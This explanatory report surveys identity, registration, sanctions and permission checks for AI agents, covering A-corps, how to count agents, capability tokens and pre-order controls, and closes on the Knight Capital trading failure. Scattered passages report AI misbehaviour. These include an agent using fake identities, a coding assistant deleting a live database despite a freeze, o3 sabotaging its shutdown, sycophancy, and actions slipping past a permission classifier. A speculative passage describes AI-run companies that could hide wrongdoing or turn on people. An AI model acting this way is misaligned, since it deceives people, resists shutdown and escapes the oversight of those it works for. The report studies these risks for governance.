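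A public register would instead connect agents to owners by law. Arbel and colleagues want agents to act through "A-corps", companies that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money, and the certificate would lead to the owner. They expect too few people to register voluntarily, and would have the law require it. (They also intend A-corps to settle which agents count as one, a separate problem from finding the owner.)

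A register helps only if somebody checks the entries. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has let software register itself automatically. South warns that this created large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable party. Paying someone to check the entries doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, possibly because dishonest sites had the most to gain from one.

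Signed web requests reveal less, because they identify the company that operates an agent but not the agent's user. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the company adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website verifies it. The website can then block the company or complain to it. According to South, the companies working on the proposal include Cloudflare and Vercel, which serve a great many websites. Signed requests are useful to a shop that wants to admit well-behaved agents and keep out anonymous scrapers, but not to an office that wants to limit letters per tenant.

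Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which show that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. South, Marro and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that an agent could prove that a real person had sent it. But if an agent with such a credential committed fraud, the victim would know only that some human was responsible.

| Design | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it reveals |
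|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The deployer | Any service, person or agent that deals with the agent | Which instance it is and its record, but not necessarily the user |
| Register of A-corps | A registrar, with legal backing | Whoever deals with the agent, and courts | The company and, through it, the human owner |
| Signed web request | The company that operates the agent | The website | The operating company |
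| Personhood credential with delegation | An organisation that confirms people are real | The service | That a real person sent the agent |

No single row meets every need. A personhood credential is enough to cap the number of letters, but recovering stolen money requires a name. A bank might reasonably insist on a registered owner for an agent that moves £50,000 but accept a signed request from one that only looks up interest rates.

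### Standards and disclosure law in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on a common approach, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents, along with a concept paper on their identity. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and led by industry, so its claim that the launch was the moment when agent risk became a compliance obligation seems too strong.

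NIST's concept paper proposed that organisations treat agents as identifiable entities instead of letting them run anonymously on shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The proposal would build on existing standards where possible, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists OAuth and OpenID Connect among the candidates. NIST followed the paper with a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026), explains why agents need the same identity foundations as people and other software.

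The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the log of its actions. These principles closely match the flight example. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

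Companies have moved faster on payments. Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists one from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout by agents and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. South worries that every vendor will have its own identity system, so that an agent will need dozens of identities to do its job.

Existing disclosure laws mostly require less than thin identity. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial nature in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law requires the agent's operator to disclose whom the agent is acting for. Because the European rule is about direct interaction with people, it may not cover an agent that only fills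 in forms for an airline's software to process.

Many agents don't even disclose that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most have no documented default of disclosing this to users or other parties.

### Getting around the link

Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home has no deployer to issue an ID. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But a basic web certificate shows only that somebody controls a web address. A similar service would probably give agents run at home stable names without identifying anyone responsible for them.

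A website can demand stronger proof, but an agent may avoid this by pretending to be a human visitor. Thin identity works best when the agent needs something the service can withhold, such as a ticket or a reply. It won't deter somebody who is using an agent to try to break in.

Agents may also invent people. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, an agent used fake identities. A service that only asks for a name has no defence against this. A credential is harder to make up if it comes from an issuer that has checked the person, but an agent could still use someone else's.

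The owner on record may be a real person who has no control over the agent. Arbel and colleagues note that people already hide behind layers of subsidiaries. They add that even innocent users have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, since any agent might do something they could be liable for. Suppose a fraudster pays someone £50 to register as the owner of a thousand agents. Investigators who trace the agents to their registered owner would find a person with no money who knows nothing about the fraud.

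Nominal owners are much less useful for getting around a cap. To send 40,000 letters under a cap of six per person, the fraudster would need 6,667 nominal owners, at a cost of more than £330,000. So a scheme that is easy to defeat when used to find a culprit may still work well for rationing access.

Thieves can get a real identity without paying its owner. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations stop attackers from getting access tokens. For high-risk uses such as bank transfers, South describes tying each token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. That doesn't help if the attacker takes over the agent itself, which has both the token and the key, or tricks it into misusing valid permissions.

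The more people trust a credential, the more damage a thief can do to its owner. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn of false accusations against users who lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The traveller in the flight example should be able to dispute a purchase even when her name is in the log.

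### Anonymity

A log that connects every agent to its user is also a record of what people buy, read and ask about. South acknowledges that the traceability needed for audits also allows detailed profiling of people across services. Hackers could steal the deployer's database, or a government could demand it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing and unusual ideas. The threat of exposure may be enough to discourage them, even if nobody looks at the log.

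One answer is to have a trusted intermediary hold the person's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This protects a whistleblower from the company that receives the complaint, but not from a court or government that can compel the intermediary to disclose it. Personhood credentials offer stronger protection because the service never receives a name, but nobody may then be able to find the person behind an anonymous threat or fraud. Any design that allows the name to be uncovered in such cases needs rules for who may uncover it and on what grounds, which Chan and colleagues leave as an open question.

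Whether an agent needs to be tied to a named person also depends on what it is doing. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They think agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps at a slower rate. Under their approach, publishing an opinion or asking a question would seldom justify an identity check.

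For the housing office, the answer could depend on the letter. A tenant who wants a boiler repaired has to give an address, so hiding the name protects very little. But a tenant who reports that the landlord is bribing an inspector has much more to lose, and the office can look into the report without knowing who sent it.

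## What counts as one agent

Once a housing office can link every letter to a tenant, it can limit that tenant's letters without knowing how many agents wrote them. It needs to tell agents apart only if it acts against a particular agent, for example by suspending one that forged evidence. It then has to decide what the suspension covers, and whether an agent that writes the next morning is the same one.

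In the story by Arbel and colleagues about the home network and the FBI, Claude and its seventeen copies work with other AI systems. Some of the Claude instances consult a service built on GPT-7, and a group of cheap Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which controls the home's devices, coordinates with them. The Qwen agents also consult MeshBoost, a mapping service with its own agents. At some point, agents use default passwords to get onto other people's networks. By the time the FBI visits, the Qwen agents no longer exist.

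The number of actors in this story depends on what one counts. There are five products: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost. There may be only four underlying models, because Amazon runs Alexa on a version of Claude. Claude alone has eighteen running copies. If all the agents were working towards a faster connection, there may be just one actor, made up of everything in the story.

Thick identity defines an agent by a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty did and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. To deter them,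 the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

### Five places to draw the boundary

Suppose a tenant's agent sends the housing office forged photographs of a boiler, and the office suspends the agent. The table gives five possible meanings of "the agent" and five events that could follow. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds.

| Unit | The tenant copies the agent | The copies get different instructions | The developer updates the weights | Two agents pool their memories | The agent deletes the sub-agent that forged the photographs |
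|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | One agent | One agent | A new agent | One, if they use the same model | Still there |
| **Instance** | Two | Two | A new agent | Two, until one stops | Gone |
| **Conversation** | Two with the same past | Two | The same agent | Unclear | Over, though a record may remain |
| **Account** | One | One | The same agent | One, if they share an account | Still there |
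| **Bundle of goals** | One or two | Probably two | Hard to tell | One or two | Still there if other agents share its goals |

Suspending the model weights over one tenant's photographs would shut out every tenant who uses that model, and the next update would end the suspension. Weights are a sensible unit only when the fault is in the model itself, for example if every copy tends to forge evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reassure an agent only if its goals survive in the weights. If each conversation has its own goals, preserving the weights would not preserve those goals.

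An instance is much more precise, but it may exist for only a few minutes. Suspending the sub-agent that forged the photographs would have no effect, because the main agent has already deleted it.

A conversation holds the tenant's instructions and the agent's record of its work, so it can continue after the developer updates the model, and the tenant could paste it into another company's model. But the sub-agent worked in a separate conversation, and suspending that conversation would leave the agent that gave the order free to start another.

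The account is the easiest unit to enforce and stays the same through almost everything in the table, but it identifies a customer rather than an agent. One account can contain an agent that forges photographs and another that books dentist's appointments, while the agents in the home-network story worked together across several companies' accounts. Thin identity is enough for suspending an account, because suspension acts against the tenant.

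Arbel and colleagues prefer to treat a bundle of goals as one agent. They compare this to John Locke's account of a person, in which beliefs and desires belong to one thinker if they work together to produce action. On this view, whether a copy is a second agent depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is for somebody to get the boiler mended, a copy that shares it is part of the same agent, but if the agent wants to be the one who gets it mended, the copy is a competitor. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical. Most people who want to climb Kilimanjaro have an indexical goal, since they wouldn't be satisfied if a friend climbed it instead.

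For deterrence, agents should be counted by their goals, but the housing office can't see those goals. Researchers can read a model's weights but understand little of what they mean, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### The argument for sanctioning agents

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this boundary even if it can trace every act to a person. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

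1. The people who make and use agents can't foresee or watch everything that agents do.
2. Liability for those people alone therefore deters too little harm.
3. Agents pursue goals, and they change course if a sanction would make those goals harder to reach.
4. A sanction deters only if it reaches the agent that acted.
5. So the law needs thick identity.

The claim about foresight is hard to dispute. An agent that organises a poetry reading has to choose a venue, a date and a guest list, and it would be of little use if a person had to approve each choice. Even explicit instructions can fail. Arbel and colleagues cite a coding assistant that ignored a freeze on changes and deleted a company's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives.

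It is less clear that liability for people deters too little. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may be unable to foresee this, but the employee can choose not to do it, so the law needs to be able to punish the employee. The comparison leaves out how much more control companies have over agents than over employees. A developer can retrain a model in a way that Walmart can't retrain an employee's character. A deployer that has to pay for all the harm can also give the agent fewer tools, run fewer copies or stop using it, even if the deployer can't predict any of the agent's mistakes.

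Arbel and colleagues note that liability fails when the responsible person is abroad, dead or penniless. But sanctioning the agent compensates the victim only if the agent has money, and agents today own nothing.

It seems right that a sanction must reach the agent that acted, but that agent doesn't always have to be defined as narrowly as a single copy of a model. If every copy tends to forge evidence, a penalty that leads the developer to retrain the model changes them all, and nobody has to find out which copy forged a particular photograph.

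### Are an agent's goals stable enough to deter it?

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether agents respond to sanctions. Arbel and colleagues claim only that agents behave as if they had goals and adjust when something gets in the way, not that agents feel fear or want anything in the way people do. For example, an agent that finds one software tool too slow will try another. They note that even bacteria move away from toxins. They have also put a simulation online in which language models face changing legal penalties, and they invite sceptics to try it.

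To be deterred, an agent has to know about the penalty, connect it with what it is about to do, and still have the same goal when the penalty arrives. A sub-agent that runs for twenty minutes loses nothing from a fine three months later. Some harm also comes from mistakes. An agent that wrongly assumes a router is open to the public isn't weighing a penalty, although a penalty might give it a reason to check.

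They describe an agent's goals as a mixture of its training data, several kinds of later training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the circumstances in which it works. The last three can change with every job, so the goals may not last. If a tenant tells an agent to stop pursuing a boiler complaint and find a new flat, a fine that makes the complaint harder to pursue no longer hinders the agent's goal.

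Experiments by Palisade Research in 2025 support both sides. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the message about never running again may just have made shutdown sound worse, and the results also show how much a few words can change a model's behaviour. o3 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

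Some tendencies persist across tasks. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of ChatGPT that flattered users even when this encouraged dangerous ideas. Tendencies like this come from training and appear in many conversations at once, while the particular task comes from the user. If agents' goals generally divide this way, the developer is the natural target for rules about the stable tendencies, and the user for rules about the task. That may leave little that belongs only to a single lasting agent.

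Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether developers and deployers should be liable, and thinks that agents' dependence on people weakens the case for treating them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues call this view dated. They cite measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months, and perhaps faster recently. This is a good reply about independence, but an agent that can work alone for a week may still have entirely different goals the week after.

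Another approach is to make agents obey the law without threatening them with sanctions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that legal scholars have relied on outdated assumptions about whether AI systems can reason about laws written in ordinary language. If a developer can train a model to follow such laws, every copy starts with the same training, so nobody has to count copies to deter them. However, the training may fail, and users can remove safeguards from models they download, so sanctions would still be useful in those cases if they worked.

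### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues rely on the A-corp (short for algorithmic corporation) rather than have courts investigate an agent's goals. This is the same AI-run company that would connect agents to their human owners. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A change of ownership would take effect only once it was on a public record.

The human owner would give an AI manager the company's digital key. Any act with a valid certificate from that key would count as the company's act. The manager could also issue narrower tokens, like those in the flight example. In the home-network story, one Claude instance might be allowed to inspect the settings but not change them, another to spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents to look at nearby routers and take notes. A bank or shop would check the certificate against a public register and wouldn't need to know how many agents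 were behind the act.

An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job. An A-corp couldn't do this, because its agents would have no separate legal existence. If a sub-agent with a valid token bought stolen goods, the company would legally be the buyer. The company would also remain a single legal actor even if its manager copied itself, changed models or deleted every sub-agent.

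An account has the same advantage, so the A-corp provides thick identity only if the agents inside it come to share goals. Arbel and colleagues give two reasons to expect that they will, both based on an agent's need for resources, above all computing power, without which it can't run.

Their incentive argument is that a manager whose goals depend on the company's money will be careful about who can spend it. Suppose the manager is booking a flight to Istanbul, and another agent, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The manager might let it compare taxi prices, then give it more authority if it proves useful. The manager would give full control only to agents it was confident shared its goals. Low-level agents wouldn't need to share them, just as a shop assistant doesn't need to share the founder's vision.

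The selection argument from Arbel and colleagues covers managers that judge badly. If two agents with conflicting goals both control a company's money, each has a reason to spend it before the other does, and the company goes broke. The companies that survive will tend to be those whose agents work towards the same goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore describe A-corps as "markets for personal identity".

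The incentive argument assumes much of what it is meant to establish. It begins with a manager that already has stable goals and some ability to tell which agents share them. If new instructions can change the manager's goals, it may not be the same agent from one week to the next, regardless of how it is registered. Selection doesn't require such a capable manager, but it works only after companies have failed, and some will harm people before they do. It also favours companies that keep their money, including any that cheat strangers and never get caught.

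Another problem is that the owner controls the company's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner could take all the company's assets as dividends and close it. They reply that an owner might do better by paying the agents "salaries", meaning permission to spend some of the money on their own goals. Unless owners do this, a fine takes money that the agent can use only as long as the owner lets it. The fine may still give the owner a reason to choose better agents, but fines on companies already work that way. The A-corp could usefully connect agents with their owners even if coherent agents never emerge inside it.

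### Three objections that Arbel and colleagues answer

Arbel and colleagues expect critics to say that they treat software like a person. They answer that their argument depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether an agent feels anything when it loses money. This answers the objection about feelings but not the doubt about stability, which also concerns behaviour.

A second objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do harm, and that A-corps would help it gather the resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what a registered company owns. A lawful way to earn money would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that benefit from an orderly market would have reason to resist a dangerous A-corp. They don't claim that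 this solves the whole problem. Confiscation would work only while the state could still enforce it, and an A-corp planning to turn on people would presumably wait until the state no longer could.

*One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related worry that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. If Harari is right, sanctions that work on agents will also give them a strong reason to conceal what they have done.

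The last objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors. Both remedies assume that people keep political control after losing much of their economic power, which is much of what the critics doubt.

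### Duties for humans only

The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as an opponent, thinks the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*" when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. On his view, a court in the home-network story would ask what the user, the developers and MeshBoost's operators each did, and could hold any of them liable without settling the metaphysical question of whether the eighteen copies of Claude were one agent.

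Sometimes none of those people seems a fair target. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks who is to blame when somebody has altered a model or merged it with another person's, and whether it always makes sense to blame the user when blaming the model's creator would be wrong. The law could still require one of them to pay, or to insure. A tenant who did nothing careless might find that harsh, but there would be somebody to claim from.

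Several American states have considered ruling out legal personhood for AI. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill says AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and wants to stop companies from blaming a self-driving car's crash on the technology, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). A Missouri bill would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

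These bans wouldn't all affect A-corps in the same way. In an A-corp, the legal person is the company, not the AI system, so a law that only denies AI systems legal personhood might not affect A-corps. Missouri's bill would rule them out, because it would bar AI systems from managing companies.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both human-like rights for AI and legal personhood of the kind companies have. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious AI system wouldn't have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems resemble swarms. They therefore treat the difficulty of counting agents as a reason to refuse personhood, while Arbel and colleagues treat it as a reason to create a company around the swarm. One can accept both points, since a company can be a legal person without anyone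 thinking it has a mind.

### Would an AI-run company shield its owner?

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than the money in the company. They think this would encourage people to register and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and make an owner pay personally, for instance if the company had too little money for the work it did. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a scheme for registering agents that combines limited liability and veil-piercing in a similar way. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

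An owner could reduce what victims recover by putting each agent in a separate company. Suppose someone has £100,000 and runs a hundred agents, one of which causes a loss of £20,000. If all the agents belong to one company, the victim can recover everything. If each agent has its own company with £1,000 in it, the victim gets £1,000 and the owner keeps the other £99,000, unless a court pierces the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, and want courts to be strict about it. But fees high enough to outweigh the savings would also discourage the honest owners whom limited liability is supposed to attract.

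Argentina may soon test some of these ideas. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies". The definition, quoted in Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, covers companies that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for ordinary operations. President Javier Milei promoted them as "non-human corporations", but each would need a human administrator to oversee it, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The bill was still in committee in late September.

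The company would be liable for harm its AI systems cause, and would have to include "Automatizada" in its name. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the three inventors of the A-corp call this "A label, not a leash". They support the liability rule, but say that without a register, digital keys or disclosure of owners, a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm.

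Finding the company may not be enough either. Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that a victim could reach the owners' personal wealth if the harm was intentional. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, asks how anyone could prove intent when the decisions came from algorithms that have no will. The bill draws on an academic proposal by the businessman Emiliano Kargieman, which included insurance, a committee of people who would share liability, and an off switch. According to Pessarini, the bill doesn't specify any of these.

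## Permissions and checks on each action

A register of owners helps the victim of an agent's mistake find someone to claim compensation from. Software that checks each action can stop some mistakes from taking effect, and nobody has to work out how many agents there are or what goals they have. If the housing office used an agent to buy boiler parts, a program could check every order before it went out and refuse any above £5,000, whether it came from the original agent or its fiftieth copy.

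Somebody has to decide what an agent may do before anyone can check its actions. Computer systems grant permission mainly through access lists and capabilities.

### Access lists and capabilities

An access list belongs to a particular resource, such as a file or an account with a supplier, and specifies who may do what with it. It might let one employee place orders and another only look at past ones. When a request arrives, the software identifies the sender and looks for that name on the list.

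A capability is a transferable token for one specific power, such as placing orders with one supplier. It works like a cinema ticket, which the usher checks without asking for a name and the holder can give to a friend. A capability attaches permission to an act that any holder may perform, rather than to a particular actor, as an access list does.

In a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and one user's capabilities are a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the table makes the two look more alike than they are, because it leaves out how permissions change. Whoever maintains an access list has to know which users exist. That is manageable for employees but hard for programs that start and stop all the time, so in practice the lists name people's accounts, not the programs those people run. Rajani,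 Garg and Rezk (2016) formally proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

Agents start and stop even more often than ordinary programs. If the purchasing agent starts six sub-agents to compare prices for ten minutes, an administrator who relies on access lists has to add six names and then remove them. Letting all six use the main agent's account is easier, but that account can also place orders. With capabilities, the purchasing agent can give each sub-agent a token that only allows it to read prices. The tokens in the flight example combine the two methods, since each grants a limited power and the airline also checks that the token names the agent using it.

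A common objection to capabilities is that nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues accept that the holder keeps the token, but they describe a way to make it useless. The manager gives the agent a token for a forwarding program instead of one for the supplier's account. The program passes orders to the supplier until the manager tells it to stop. After that, the agent's token no longer works, and neither do any copies the agent gave to sub-agents.

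### The confused deputy

A well-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy told the story, with some details changed, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's notes on possible errors. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare, and Tymshare let it write to files in the compiler's directory so that it could save those statistics. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote its notes over the records.

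The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had permission to write in that directory. But Tymshare had granted the permission for the statistics, and the compiler used it on behalf of a customer. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone else's purpose. Knowing the actor isn't enough to prevent this, because the compiler was the actor both when it saved the statistics and when it destroyed the billing records.

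Hardy considered having the compiler reject the billing file by name. But the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare instead let the compiler choose, for each request, between its own authority and the customer's. That worked until some programs needed more than two sources of authority. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the file that receives the notes. A customer without a token for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it.

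An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position, because it often works for several people. An advice service might let its agent read every tenant's file. If one tenant asks about a neighbour's case, the filing system receives a request from an agent on its list and opens the neighbour's file. The service could avoid this by giving the agent, for each conversation, a capability for that tenant's file alone. (The security company Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* discusses the same risk in servers that connect agents to tools.)

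A program that uses capabilities can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to a person who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door. An agent that holds tokens for forty tenants' files could use the wrong token, so it is safer to supply one token per conversation than to rely on the model to choose.

### Checking an order before it goes out

Permission to order from a supplier doesn't specify which orders an agent may place. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a network rule can let an agent reach a payment service without limiting what it pays. The limits people care about usually concern parameters such as the amount and recipient, which the model generates when it acts.

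Suppose the housing office's agent wants to buy 12 thermostats at £38 each. Before it can order them, it has to send a request to a separate checking program, giving the type of action, the supplier, the goods, the delivery address and the total of £456. The program identifies the agent from the credential it used to connect, then applies the office's policy:

| Total cost of the order | Supplier gives a full refund | No refund |
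|---|---|---|
| Up to £100 | Allow | Allow |
| Over £100 and up to £500 | Allow | Ask the purchasing manager |
| Over £500 and up to £5,000 | Ask the purchasing manager | Ask the purchasing manager and the finance director |
| Over £5,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

The policy also refuses orders from suppliers the office hasn't approved, and any type of action it doesn't mention.

The order for thermostats goes through because the office can return them. An order for a made-to-measure window at the same price, £456, goes to the purchasing manager because a wrong measurement would cost the office the full amount.

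*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a similar choice between permitting, reviewing and denying an action. Its system, AgentBound, derives a verdict from each of three sources and applies the strictest: the agent's delegated authority, rules the owner has signed, and the website's description of what the action does, including whether it is reversible. In one example, an agent has the authority to launch an advertising campaign, but the owner's rules require review, so a person has to approve it.

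Under this design, approval can't extend the agent's authority. If the housing office has delegated no more than £5,000 and the agent asks to buy a £5,200 boiler, the manager can't approve the purchase until someone with the power to raise the limit has done so.

If the description comes from the shop's website, the agent can't label its own purchase refundable. But the shop may wrongly call a purchase refundable to make the sale, so the office might do better to keep its own list of suppliers that give refunds.

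The number of requests that reach a person depends on where the office sets the tiers. Tallam reports that under AITH, another system for delegating authority to agents, 79.5% of actions went ahead automatically, the software blocked 14.4%, and 6.1% went to a person. At that rate, 1,000 orders a day would produce 61 requests, or about two hours' work at two minutes each. Lower thresholds would send more mistakes to the manager, but approval fatigue could make each review less careful.

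When an agent attempts a type of action that the policy doesn't cover, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses it and records the attempt, so that staff can decide whether to write a rule for it. The system keeps one entry per type of action, because an agent that keeps retrying a refused action could otherwise fill the log. Each entry contains the names of the parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are private.

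For other requests, the program records the decision and the version of the policy it applied. Each entry in Oswal and Cadeddu's record carries a signature and a code computed from earlier entries, so if someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. AgentBound produces a signed receipt, which would let an auditor rerun the decision under the rules that applied at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole record, though anyone with an earlier copy could show the change.

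### What the checks cost, and whether they work

Neither paper reports a test of whether these checks prevent harm. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for the company that makes the system, run most of it in a few private pilots and say their paper is "not an evaluation". Kaul and colleagues present only a design and a plan for testing it.

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a component that should have verified the record but checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported this because it had found no errors, but a component that isn't connected to anything finds no errors either. The housing office could guard against this by submitting a forbidden order every morning and confirming that the program refuses it.

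The checks also slow agents down, since every action has to wait for a decision. If the checking program stops working, the system has to either refuse every action or allow every action. Oswal and Cadeddu choose refusal because allowing every action would remove the protection just when something had gone wrong, although refusal means a single fault can stop every agent in the company. They found that an agent with these checks needed several times as much code as one without, although later agents could reuse most of it.

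A simpler option is to put the checks inside the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu think this is enough for an agent with a few fixed actions, if it deals with nobody outside the organisation and no outsider will need proof of what it did. But a single fault or careless update can disable both the agent and its safeguards.

Either kind of check can stop only the actions that pass through it. AgentBound offers no guarantee if an agent can reach a shop directly. Tallam cites a test of Claude Code's permission system, which uses a classifier to judge whether to allow an action. In that test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files. In deliberately ambiguous cases, the system missed 81% of what it should have stopped. A program that compares £456 with £500 avoids that kind of misjudgement, but it can apply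 only rules that somebody has stated exactly.

### Checks on stock market orders

Automated trading has had checks like these for longer. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule for brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is outside set limits or it seems to duplicate another. The controls must also reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a total credit or capital limit. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which announced the rule, only authorised people may use the trading systems. These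 controls can stop a single firm's orders, whereas a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone.

The rule combines checks on actions with a named actor who answers for them. The broker must, with limited exceptions, have direct and exclusive control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers both orders that a person enters and orders that a computer generates.

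The staff also explain that when one broker trades through another, the broker with market access sets a credit limit for the other broker as a whole and doesn't have to set one for each of that broker's customers. A supplier could similarly give the housing office a single credit limit and leave the office to divide it among its agents.

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had limits that weren't connected to its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this contributed to a disaster on 1 August 2012. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The firm's servers still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once kept a running total of shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the total was high enough, but in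 2005 Knight moved the running total elsewhere and didn't retest the code.

In July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital failed to copy an update to one of eight servers, and on 1 August incoming orders activated the old code there. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering over 397 million shares, and lost more than $460 million.

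The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of individual orders probably wouldn't have stopped them, but a working limit on the total would have. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but hadn't linked it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it had sold without owning. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

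Knight relied on people to notice the problem. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The screen that senior staff used to monitor risk didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too.

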